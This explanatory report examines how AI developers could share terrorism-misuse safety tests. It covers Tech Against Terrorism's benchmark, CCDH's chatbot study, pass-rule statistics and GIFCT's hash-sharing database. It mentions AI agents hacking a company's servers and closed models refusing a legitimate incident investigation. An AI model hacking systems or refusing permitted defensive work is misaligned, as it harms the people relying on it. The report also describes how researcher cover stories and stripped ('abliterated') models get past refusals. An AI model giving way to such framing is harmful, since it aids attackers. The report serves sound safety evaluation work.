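# Sharing terrorism safety tests among AI developers: how an industry task force could be organised

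## Why terrorism testing is fragmented today

A few of the people who use AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini are planning violence. Developers train their models to refuse to help them, and both developers and outsiders test how reliably the models refuse. Most of that effort has gone into biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Terrorism by ordinary means, such as a car bomb or a rifle, has received much less attention, and the existing tests come from separate groups that use different methods. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation, published its own test and offered the process behind it to the industry "as a task force", as The National reported in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). A task force in this sense is a standing group of developers and outside experts that builds, runs and maintains a common test. How to organise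 one depends first on what the test consists of and what the members could share with one another.

### How a safety benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of requests, called prompts, and a scoring rule. Testers use the same benchmark on many models so that they can compare the results. They send each prompt to the model, record the answer and pass it to a grader, either a person or another AI model, who decides whether the model refused or helped. The score is usually a proportion, so a model that helps in 30 answers out of 100 has a failure rate of 30 per cent. Some testers also weight the answers by severity, so that help with a mass killing counts for more than help with a slogan.

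Most of the difficulty is in grading the answers. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are plain refusals, 25 comply outright, and 15 open with a warning and then supply what the user asked for, which testers call hedged compliance. A grader who reads only the opening lines will record 75 refusals, while one who reads to the end will record 60. Graders must also decide what counts as help. A grader who counts only uplift, the help an answer gives beyond what a person could find by ordinary search, will pass answers that a stricter grader would fail. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless, so careful testers add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a history student's question about a famous bombing, to catch over-refusal.

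In red teaming, experts play the adversary. They rephrase a request, invent a cover story, or continue a conversation over many messages, adapting to the model's answers. They can find weaknesses that no fixed list of prompts would reveal. But two red teams rarely try the same things with the same persistence, so their findings are a poor basis for ranking models. Testers can still turn a red team's discovery into a prompt, add it to a fixed list, and use it on every model from then on.

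### What there is to share

Developers who agreed to "share" a terrorism test could mean any of five things, each with its own price.

- The taxonomy is the ordered list of kinds of misuse that the test should cover, for example recruitment or the choice of a target. It need contain no dangerous detail. Without a common one, two developers can both report good results on "extremism" and have tested different things.
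- Anyone who holds the prompts can repeat the test exactly. A developer can also train a model on them, and the score will then rise while the model's behaviour elsewhere stays as it was. Testers guard against this with hidden prompts, which they withhold from developers.
- Common grading rules allow two laboratories to mark the same answer alike. To judge uplift, though, the rules may have to describe what a useful answer contains, and that makes them an information hazard: true information whose spread could help someone do harm.
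- Results range from one score per model to the full text of every answer. Customers and governments can compare products by their scores, and an attacker can use the same scores to pick the weakest model. The full answers may contain the harmful material itself.
- Fixes are the changes in training, filtering or monitoring by which a developer closed a gap. They could spare competitors the same work, which is one reason a company might keep them to itself.

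Companies share little of this with one another publicly. Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, complains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish what they find. By contrast, he says, public rankings of models' intelligence, speed and price change within hours of a release. Hadley offers an alternative, so he is not neutral, but the developers' own documents support his claims, at least on terrorism.

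### Terrorism in the developers' frameworks

The largest developers publish risk frameworks that name the dangers they will measure in their most capable models and describe how they will respond. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026), an analysis for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as they stood in August 2026. None of the three treated terrorism and violent extremism as a risk area of its own. OpenAI's came closest, by naming terrorists among the people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Heath consults as a red teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he has some knowledge of the practice and also a stake in it.

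OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid terrorist use in their usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also report some testing in their system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model. OpenAI listed extremism as a category in a benchmark of disallowed content for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic listed it as a red-teaming scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. As Heath points out, neither company defined extremism in those cards, so readers cannot know whether the two tested the same behaviour. He found no similar language in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

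Governments have drawn up similar lists. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major laboratories to test models before release. According to Hadley, these agreements apply to cyber, biological and chemical risks, so they cover terrorism only when it takes one of those forms. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, described the same three priorities among companies and government institutes in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

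These lists follow from a concern with catastrophe. Casper and his co-authors count an AI-enabled terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds they took from definitions in certain laws on advanced AI. Most terrorist attacks are smaller. The National reported that the car bomb that exploded near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20 others. On those figures, the attack would fall below the casualty threshold, yet Tech Against Terrorism presents it as an early lethal case of AI as an operational assistant.

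### The dispute over the threat

Heath attributes part of the gap to an unsettled argument about how much terrorists gain from AI. Tech Against Terrorism is on the alarmed side. Its incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases, at least 11 AI tools and links to more than 70 deaths, according to the launch announcement as carried by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The tracker covers "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", so it could include a school shooting with no political aim. A link to a death also does not mean that AI caused it. In the Red Fort case, the plotters' engineer researched with both ChatGPT and YouTube, and the published account does not show what he could have done with YouTube alone.

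Better evidence of routine use comes from interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, is the interviewer's account. The former members said the group had built AI into its everyday work since 2023, for uses including devising tactics, studying failed attacks and improving its own security. "AI gives you accuracy," one former commander told her. The interviews record the fighters' own judgements of what helped them and don't measure how much it helped. The interviewer says the cases fall short of the catastrophes that AI safety experts warn of, but argues that small gains can build up into new abilities.

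Sceptics accept that terrorists use chatbots but doubt that this changes much. Terrorists have tended to choose weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. While governments worried in the 2000s about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and then about destructive cyberattacks, attackers were turning to knives and vehicles. Sceptics argue that a chatbot speeds up translation, propaganda and research on a target without giving a group a new ability, and that the time officials spend on AI is taken from other counter-terrorism work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI will probably reinforce existing trends, such as lone attackers and online propaganda, and is less likely to create new forms of terrorism. According to GNET (2026), extremists are well behind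 cybercriminals in the scale and skill of their use of AI.

*The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, is the most detailed study of one movement, and its findings fall between the two camps. Broekaert and Clarke searched the Islamic State's main chat server for discussion of AI. They found supporters who asked chatbots about explosives and code, but serious ideas were more common than demonstrated results. Like other chatbot users, supporters often wanted help breaking complicated material into manageable steps. Broekaert and Clarke also found little evidence that AI-made propaganda had brought in more recruits. They conclude that AI has so far extended earlier practice rather than transformed it.

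They caution that small savings of effort can compound, much as jihadists' use of the internet grew from a few static websites into the backbone of much of their recruitment. They also say that the public record is thin because the authorities never disclose many of the plots they foil. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, adds that existing knowledge is scattered among intelligence agencies, technology companies and independent researchers. A count of 30 cases could therefore be too low, even if it overstates the part AI played in each.

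This dispute matters more for how much money a task force deserves than for what it should test. If the sceptics are right that terrorists keep to simple means, the questions worth testing are about guns, homemade bombs and targets, and a programme built around engineered plagues focuses on the less likely danger. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, criticises both the American government and the AI industry for this focus.

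### Outside tests with scores that do not match

Several outside groups have tried to fill the gap. Heath lists two one-off academic exercises. Researchers writing for West Point's counter-terrorism centre analysed 2,250 requests across five platforms in 2024. A 2025 benchmark called XGuard tested models with 3,840 prompts on recruitment, propaganda, tactical advice and attack instructions. Safeguards failed in both at what Heath calls meaningful rates. He considers Tech Against Terrorism's July 2026 benchmark the first specifically about terrorism, although XGuard, as he describes it, comes close.

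The test that drew the most press attention came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN. In November and December 2025, their researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys on ten popular chatbots and tested 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They included clues to the user's intentions that a chatbot ought to notice, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of violent misogynists. On average, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent.

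Results varied widely between products. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half. Claude also discouraged the user in 76 per cent of responses, but My AI did not do so reliably, so a product that refused to help did not necessarily try to talk the user out of violence. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, though still striking.

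Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. Google and OpenAI replied that they had introduced new models since the tests. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Google also said its internal review had found that the current Gemini responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts and gave nothing "actionable" beyond what a library or the open web would provide. The point about newer models is fair, because a score applies to only one version of a model and a study that nobody repeats goes out of date within months. But outsiders have only Google's word for how the newer model performed.

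The second part concerns the grading rule. ChatGPT gave a user interested in school violence maps of a high school campus. If such maps are on the open web, a grader who counts only uplift, meaning help beyond what ordinary search provides, might pass the answer. A grader who asks whether the chatbot should have recognised the danger would fail it. So would Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, who wrote that such requests called for "an immediate and total refusal". Tech Against Terrorism grades on uplift, so its failure rate and CCDH's 75 per cent measure different things.

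The Christchurch Call Foundation and the non-profit Digital Public Square are developing a third approach. The foundation grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain that earlier tests mostly neglected long conversations, in which safeguards can weaken and chatbots tend to flatter users more. Their benchmark has three stages. First, the team writes opening messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send, and a panel that includes people who work with those leaving violent extremism checks them for realism. A simulated user then carries on a conversation with the chatbot. Finally, judges score the whole conversation against a rubric developed with experts, and the team compares the AI judges' scores with the human judges'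 scores, treating the experts' verdict as the standard.

Windeler and Rice plan to release results later in 2026 and have invited other researchers to use the dataset and toolkit. They credit CCDH's study as a model for using experts and human annotators, but their results will not be comparable with CCDH's because the new benchmark measures something different. A chatbot could refuse every question about weapons and still do badly on the new benchmark by repeatedly agreeing that a user's grievance justified violence. It could also argue well against the grievance but still give the user the campus map.

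## Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark and its offer to the industry

Tech Against Terrorism began its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark as a small, self-funded experiment. It published a pilot at the United Nations in New York on 1 July 2026 and a much larger second round on 9 October. Developers who accepted its offer of a task force would start from this benchmark, so the design matters to them as much as the headline results.

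### How the pilot worked

Hadley's team began with a taxonomy of ways terrorists could misuse AI. Hadley counts 152, sorted into four domains and 13 smaller groups, while the launch press release, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), gives 151. The discrepancy does not affect the results, because the pilot tested only 26 kinds of misuse, about one in six.

The team put each request to the models in three ways. In one version the user declared a harmful purpose, in another the user gave no purpose, and in a third the user claimed to be a researcher. The technical content stayed the same, so that the team could see how far the stated purpose changed the answer. The tests were "single-shot", which in Hadley's usage means one question and one answer. The testers did not follow up, try again after a refusal or use known tricks for getting round safeguards, and they asked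 only in English. (The National explained "single-shot" as showing the model an example first, which is a different technique.)

The 27 models came from companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Four were closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls. The other 23 were open-weight models, which developers publish as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Two of these were stripped models, which people other than the developers had altered so that they no longer refused requests. The sources often call such models "abliterated". The team included them as a worst case and compared them with the unaltered versions.

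To measure uplift, the team graded the difference between each model answer and what a competent person could find through ordinary web searches in a similar time. An AI agent gathered the material for comparison by running searches equivalent to the request. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the team also considered accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

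This is a better test of danger than a count of refusals, but it makes the score depend on the agent that searches. If the agent searches badly, common knowledge will look like uplift. The baseline also changes over time. Once somebody posts a clear explanation online, an answer that counted as uplift in July may not count in October, even though the model has not changed.

The press release describes "almost 2,500" prompts, while Hadley writes of nearly 2,500 graded responses. Hadley's description must be right, because sending 2,500 different prompts to 27 models would have produced 67,500 answers. Each model therefore gave about 92 answers. If each request went out in all three versions, that makes about 31 separate requests, or little more than one for each kind of misuse. The pilot could show a good deal about the 27 models as a group, but a judgement on how one model handled one kind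 of misuse would rest on three or four answers. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives a slightly lower total, "more than 2,300" requests, but the difference is too small to affect these points.

### What the pilot found

Models refused outright in 57 per cent of the answers and gave hedged compliance in another 15 per cent. About a third of all the answers gave uplift, meaning they went beyond what a search would find. Since 43 per cent were not full refusals, roughly one in ten of all answers seems to have given the user something without providing uplift.

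The user's stated purpose had a large effect. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the user claimed to be doing research. DW made the effect look smaller by comparing the 42 per cent with 32 per cent, which is the share of usable answers across the whole pilot. Hadley's explanation is that safety training gives a model two aims, helping genuine researchers and refusing attackers, which conflict when a user claims to be a researcher. A model may be right to tell a researcher more than it tells a declared attacker, but anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the model has no way to check.

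Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests on operational security (how a group hides its activities), planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. If terrorists prefer simple means, as the sceptics argue, the models were weakest on some of the most likely requests. But some of these are requests where a model adds least to what a search engine provides, so a low refusal rate on knives does not imply an equally high rate of uplift.

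On the most serious subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search baseline, and nine gave accurate operational detail. Claude and Falcon3, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Open-weight models with intact safeguards did not do consistently worse than closed ones.

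Hadley regards all these figures as lower bounds, since a real attacker would persist after a refusal. That is reasonable for the 26 kinds of misuse in the pilot, but it does not follow for the rest of the taxonomy, where the models might do better or worse than the average.

### The October round

The second round had 627 requests. The National reported that, of the 134 models Tech Against Terrorism rated, 81 gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. The other two, both from Anthropic according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, passed provisionally. Some outlets ran headlines that three in five models had failed, and others that all but two had given useful information. Both claims are accurate, because the 51 models that gave useful advice but no complete answer neither failed nor passed.

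The outlets disagree more seriously about how many models took part. LBC reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, leaving 28 unranked. ČT24 (2026), the Czech public news channel, also gives a total of 162, which it breaks down into 116 standard models, 13 adapted to a special field, and 13 stripped models. These groups add up to only 142, leaving 20 models unexplained, and no combination of them matches the 134 ranked models that LBC reports.

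It is therefore unclear whether the 134 models include the 13 stripped models, all of which failed. The failure rate for models with their safeguards in place is 56 per cent (68 of 121) if they are included and 60 per cent if they are not.

Standard models gave a usable answer to 1.9 per cent of requests from users who declared a terrorist purpose and to 16.9 per cent from users who claimed to be doing safety research, nearly nine times the rate. Some models performed much worse than the low average for declared terrorists suggests. LBC reports that 24 models gave a complete answer to a user who had announced an intention to cause mass harm, and at least 11 of these were not among the 13 stripped models.

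Stripped models answered between 87 and 92 per cent of requests on average. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the benchmark as Meta released it, and about 3 after someone had stripped it. Tech Against Terrorism found that stripped versions of popular open-weight models appear online within three days of release on average. It also found more than 29,000 collections of files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards.

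That number is a count of advertisements, and many of the collections may be copies of one another or have few users. Tech Against Terrorism reported no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one stripped model that a self-described National Socialist had turned into a paid chatbot. The finding about stripped models is still a problem for a task force, because a developer can correct a failure in a closed model for every user, but once someone has altered and reposted an open-weight model, the developer can only correct the failure in its next model.

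### Why the two rounds do not show a trend

Compliance with declared attackers fell from 17 per cent in July to 1.9 per cent in October. Most of what lay behind the figures had changed between the two months, so they do not establish a ninefold improvement.

The July average seems to cover all 27 models, including the two stripped ones, while the October figure covers only standard models. The stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If they complied at the same rates whatever purpose the user gave, they contributed seven of the July average's 17 percentage points, and without them it falls to about 11 per cent. On the same assumptions, the July figure for users who claimed to be researchers falls from 42 to about 38 per cent.

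The requests also changed. In July they covered 26 kinds of misuse, with about 92 prompts per model, and in October there were 627 prompts. The larger set may contain a greater share of requests that are easy to refuse. The selection of models changed as well. In the pilot, 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, and Tech Against Terrorism rated about five times as many models in October.

The grading may also have changed. In July the team graded answers against a web search. According to CBS News, the October test records only whether the model supplied the requested material, not whether anyone could use it, which is closer to a test of willingness than of uplift. A model that recited something from an encyclopaedia could therefore pass in July and fail in October. The July results were also mostly shares of answers, while the best-known October result is a share of models. A model that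 gives one complete answer in 627 counts as a failure in October, but the same answer would have moved the July average by a fraction of a per cent.

To find out whether models had improved, Tech Against Terrorism would have to put some of the same requests to the old and new versions of each model and grade the answers by the same rule.

### What it takes to pass

A model fails the October test if it gives one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100 overall. The score measures how consistently the model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects.

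Every model that failed seems to have done so because it gave at least one complete answer. Of the 134 models, 81 (60 per cent) gave such an answer, which matches the "three in five" that CBS News reports as failing. Probably no model, therefore, failed on the threshold of 90 alone. A high score was also not enough to pass. Falcon3-7B scored 99 and the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, but only the two Anthropic models passed.

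A rule that allows no errors is attractive when the subject is mass killing, because a single useful answer may be all an attacker needs. The drawback is that the result depends on how many questions the testers ask. If a model gives a complete answer to a fraction *p* of dangerous requests, and each answer is independent of the others, its chance of getting through *n* requests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that errs once in 1,000 requests has an 82 per cent chance of passing a test of 200 requests and a 55 per cent chance of passing a test of 600.

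| How often the model errs | Chance of passing 100 requests | 200 requests | 600 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Once in 1,000 | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| Once in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

A host (the organisation that holds the test material and runs the test for the members) could therefore make the whole industry look more dangerous just by adding questions. Only requests on mass-casualty subjects can trigger the rule, so fewer than 627 count in the October round, but the same arithmetic applies.

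The result also depends on luck, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A developer whose model errs once in 1,000 times has a 55 per cent chance of passing a test of 600 requests. If the host allows three independent attempts, the chance of passing at least one rises to 91 per cent. Even a model that makes no error in 600 requests could have a true error rate as high as about one in 200, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

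Many of the October verdicts may have been this close. LBC reports that 41 models gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information. If these are what the pass rule calls "complete" answers, the other 40 models that failed each did so because of three or fewer answers out of 627. Some of them might not have failed if they had been tested again.

Mistakes in grading have the same effect. If the grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as a complete dangerous one, a perfect model will fail a test of 600 requests 45 per cent of the time. Hadley told CBS News that his organisation could "do this benchmark for $500". With 627 requests to each of 134 models, that is less than a cent per answer. If the $500 includes grading, software must have done almost all of it, because a person spending one minute on each of the 84,000 answers would need 1,400 hours.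 Automated grading is common and can work well, but under this rule human experts should at least check every answer that would fail a model.

These calculations assume that errors occur at random, but often they do not. A model may have a blind spot, such as a weapon that its safety training never covered, and fail every time a user asks about it. The range of subjects tested then matters more than the number of questions, and the pilot's uneven results suggest that such blind spots are common. A host could address both kinds of error by publishing the number of errors, the number of requests and a margin of uncertainty for each subject, and by reporting any complete mass-casualty answer to the developer as a fault to correct, whatever the overall result.

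Another gap is that, under the two conditions CBS News reports, a model that refused every question would not fail. Scale Labs' own benchmark, FORTRESS, tests for this kind of over-refusal by pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one.

The two passes also provide little evidence of how the models respond to users who persist. Within 12 hours, US government auditors got Claude and three other chatbots to help plan terror attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

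### What Tech Against Terrorism offered

The term "task force" comes from The National's report in July. Tech Against Terrorism makes a narrower offer in the press release, saying it is willing to work directly with developers to embed its taxonomy in their pre-release testing and red teaming. Hadley adds that the group is ready to help build in safeguards from the start.

A developer could accept this offer without meeting a competitor. The host would explain its list of misuses, and the developer would use it in its own private tests. But if each developer then wrote its own prompts and grading rules, the results would be no more comparable than they are now. The offer does not commit a company to publish its results or tell other companies about a weakness. It also leaves open whether developers would see the benchmark's prompts.

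Elsewhere, Hadley has described something closer to a task force. He wants a network that would connect experts on terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse with the training, tools and knowledge of threats they need to evaluate models. Its members would work to common standards and publish their findings. He thinks the most serious gap in the field is between AI safety researchers and the people who deal with these harms every day. The network would be broader than a terrorism task force and would give outside experts the leading role. Hadley did not say who would belong to it, who would pay or who would settle disputes.

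By October the organisation was asking for much more. According to The National, it wanted developers to test how hard it is to strip the safeguards from a model before releasing it, and to publish the result. If a new model failed a shared test, the developer should withhold it and the results should go to governments. ČT24 quotes a wider demand that nobody should offer or sell a model that has failed an independent safety evaluation, and that every company in the distribution chain should check. Tech Against Terrorism also asked governments and companies to support independent benchmarks, "ours and others", and to publish which models do well so that schools, parents and businesses can choose safer ones. Such rankings could also help attackers find the weakest models.

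Under the July offer, a host would lend developers a taxonomy and give advice they could ignore. The October demands would let the host's test decide whether a company may release a model, which would give the host great power over that company and make an uncertain pass rule a serious problem. By the October standard, as few as two of the 134 models would have been allowed to stay on the market, depending on how the rule treated the 51 that neither failed nor passed. Companies that might welcome help with testing could reasonably hesitate to join a body that was also campaigning for this power.

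The coverage of the two rounds includes replies from companies but does not report that any developer accepted the offer. In Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023), Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, mentioned a collaboration between Microsoft and Tech Against Terrorism to improve the AI content safety service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. This shows that a developer has found the organisation's knowledge useful, but the work concerned one company's product and came nearly three years before the benchmark.

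### Objections and replies

Hugging Face gave the most detailed response to the October round. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that the benchmark was welcome as "one signal amongst many" for guiding safety research. But he objected to the recommendations, saying that some were incompatible with open research and were not among the solutions that groups including academics and open-source developers usually propose. He thought they could make the wider AI ecosystem less safe.

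Jernite also argued that nobody should equate "abliterated" with "harmful", because a model that refuses dangerous requests may refuse useful ones too. He gave the example of his own company, Hugging Face, which tried to use advanced closed models to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked its servers. The models misclassified the work as an attack and refused, so the company turned to Chinese open-weight models. The case is good evidence that over-refusal can harm defenders, but weaker evidence for abliterated models in particular, because CBS News describes the Chinese models only as open-weight, and a company investigating an attack could also use a model with looser limits for verified professionals.

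How far the two sides disagree depends on what Tech Against Terrorism is asking for. CBS News summarises one proposal as prohibiting stripped models from public repositories. The National quotes a milder version, in which companies would keep stripped copies that fail an independent test out of search results, recommendations and app stores, and people would have to verify their identity before obtaining them. Researchers could still get a stripped model under that version, but not anonymously, and many open-source developers would resist that too. Hugging Face hosts these models and has an interest in the outcome. Still, Jernite accepted the benchmark and rejected the policy, so a task force that confined itself to testing might keep companies like his as members.

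Meta replied that Llama 3.1, which it introduced in 2024, undergoes safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and that its use policy forbids harmful or illegal uses. The original model's score of 97 is consistent with Meta's account of its testing. But the use policy will not deter someone who removes a model's safeguards to plan an attack, and Meta's reply, as reported, does not address how easily others can remove them.

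On 8 October, Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies it named and invited comment, then published them the next day. A large company could hardly repeat the tests in that time, let alone correct a fault or show that the grader had made a mistake. In the organisation's defence, the main weakness, that models answer people who claim to be researchers, had been public since July. Longer notice would have made little difference for stripped models, because the developer cannot recall them, but it could have made a real difference for closed models. A standing task force would need an agreed notice period.

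Another criticism concerns uplift. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that would-be attackers can already find information about bombs and printed guns fairly easily, and that AI was unlikely to make their attacks more successful. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of it, but says that models make the search faster, easier and more complete, and that the greater danger is a chatbot that coaches someone through a plan. The pilot partly addresses Dass's criticism by using a search baseline to exclude what an ordinary search would return. It provides no evidence for Hadley's point about coaching, however, because its testers never went beyond a single answer. The benchmark that Windeler and Rice are developing is better suited to testing that point because it scores whole conversations.

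The last group of objections concerns the host. Tech Against Terrorism describes the benchmark as self-funded, so no developer paid for it, but the organisation as a whole has other supporters. The United Nations launched it in 2016, and its website lists the governments of the United Kingdom, Spain and Switzerland among its backers. CBS News adds Canada and Korea. Chinese developers, among others, might doubt the neutrality of a host that depends on these governments, although a Chinese model ranked near the top in the pilot and two French models ranked near the bottom.

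Tech Against Terrorism also offers technology companies bronze, silver and gold partnerships, with services including help with regulation and tools for detecting terrorist content. A company could therefore be a partner of the organisation that grades its models. Competitors would want to know whether partners saw results earlier or got more help fixing faults.

Hadley also has a business interest in AI as chief executive of QuantSpark, which CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's counter-terrorism centre, describes as an "AI innovation consultancy". None of the reporting on the benchmark suggests that QuantSpark has gained from it. But the director of a task force could learn the weaknesses of models months before their release, and some of QuantSpark's clients might be choosing between those models or competing with their developers. Hadley has called for support for other groups'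 benchmarks as well as his own, which would partly address the conflict of interest because rival tests would expose a biased one. Developers who handed over unreleased models would probably also want a written rule on outside work, and someone other than Hadley to enforce it.

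## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism: shared fingerprints and incident alerts

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit through which technology companies share information about terrorism. Its members include Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and, since 2025, Anthropic. It runs a shared database that helps platforms recognise terrorist images and videos, and an alert system for attacks. It has also begun to study AI, which makes it the obvious alternative to Tech Against Terrorism as host of a shared test.

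### From four companies to a non-profit

In the mid-2010s, an Islamic State recruiter might approach someone on a large social network and then move the conversation to a smaller one with fewer moderators, so no single company could follow the whole process. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025) is an insider account by GIFCT's executive director and one of its senior directors. It describes how governments and the United Nations called the companies to meetings about terrorist content, where their representatives began comparing notes in hallways and during coffee breaks. As government pressure grew, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched a shared database in December 2016 and founded GIFCT in June 2017.

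The four companies still ran the forum themselves in March 2019, when a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million uploads of the video within 24 hours. The attack persuaded the founders that they needed a common procedure for emergencies. More companies also wanted to join, and Fink and Saltman explain that an independent organisation could assess applicants more consistently than competing companies could. GIFCT became a separate non-profit in 2020 and in June named Nicholas Rasmussen as its first full-time executive director (GIFCT, 2020).

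The founders still hold most of the power. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have seats on the Operating Board as founding companies, and the members elect up to two more companies each year. Discord and Twitch hold the elected seats for 2026, and Meta chairs the board. X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*.

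The board also provides the operating budget, although GIFCT introduced compulsory membership dues in 2025. GIFCT received about $3.8 million that year and spent $3.2 million, of which only $216,000 went on the database and incident alerts and $1.2 million on support for members. It also funds the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which published Heath's comparison of the developers' risk frameworks.

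Companies have to meet six criteria to join. They must:

- ban terrorist or violent extremist activity in a public policy
- let users report content and appeal against decisions
- show interest in technical tools against terrorism
- publish regular figures on the content they take down
- commit publicly to the UN's principles on business and human rights
- support civil society groups that challenge extremism.

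GIFCT's staff help applicants fill the gaps, and then the members and the board confirm the new member. Three companies published their first transparency report in 2025 while receiving this help, which suggests that a body can get companies to disclose more if they want to join it. GIFCT had 39 members by the end of 2025.

### How the hash-sharing database works

A hash is a short digital fingerprint that identifies a file without containing it. Members use hashes to warn one another about terrorist images and videos without passing on the files:

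1. A member finds a terrorist video on its own platform and computes a hash of it. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.
2. The member checks the video against GIFCT's taxonomy, which sets out what belongs in the database, and adds the hash with a label such as "glorification". It shares no data about the user who posted the video.
3. When somebody uploads a file to a second platform, that platform computes a hash and looks for a match in the database.
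4. If there is a match, the second platform can send the file to a human reviewer. It then decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

A hash of a picture or video usually still matches a copy with small changes, such as resizing, but a heavily edited copy needs a new hash. Within 48 hours of the Christchurch attack, members had hashed more than 800 visually distinct versions of the killer's video.

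At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and only about 200 texts. Most hashes carry a label for the behaviour shown. 76 per cent of these labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16 per cent for graphic violence, 6 per cent for recruitment and instruction, and 2 per cent for imminent threats. Most of the experience GIFCT's members share is therefore with propaganda. To write and grade a test of attack planning, a task force would need people who know about weapons and operations.

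### How incident alerts work

GIFCT's staff and members watch for attacks whose effects may spread to their platforms. They shared information about 113 violent incidents in 2025, and GIFCT activated its formal procedure, the Incident Response Framework, for 14 of them. Since a revision in September 2025, the framework has had three kinds of alert. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers attacks that the attacker or an accomplice filmed. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attacks where the attacker left no film but had a significant online presence. GIFCT issues an Incident Advisory when the facts are still unclear, as it did on 10 November 2025, the day of the Red Fort bombing in Delhi.

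The procedure is strictest for filmed attacks. The Operating Board must formally decide to activate the alert. GIFCT then reviews the material and tells its members and the relevant governments that it is circulating. Members add hashes of the film to the database under a label for that attack, so other platforms can find copies. Afterwards, GIFCT sends members an intelligence bulletin and holds a debriefing open to governments and civil society groups.

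Filmed attacks have become a larger part of this work. GIFCT activated the procedure for two of them in 2025. In 2026, it recorded four Perpetrator Content Incidents on its *News & Updates* page between May and mid-September, and announced another five by late October. Some of the increase could come from GIFCT using this alert more readily under the revised framework.

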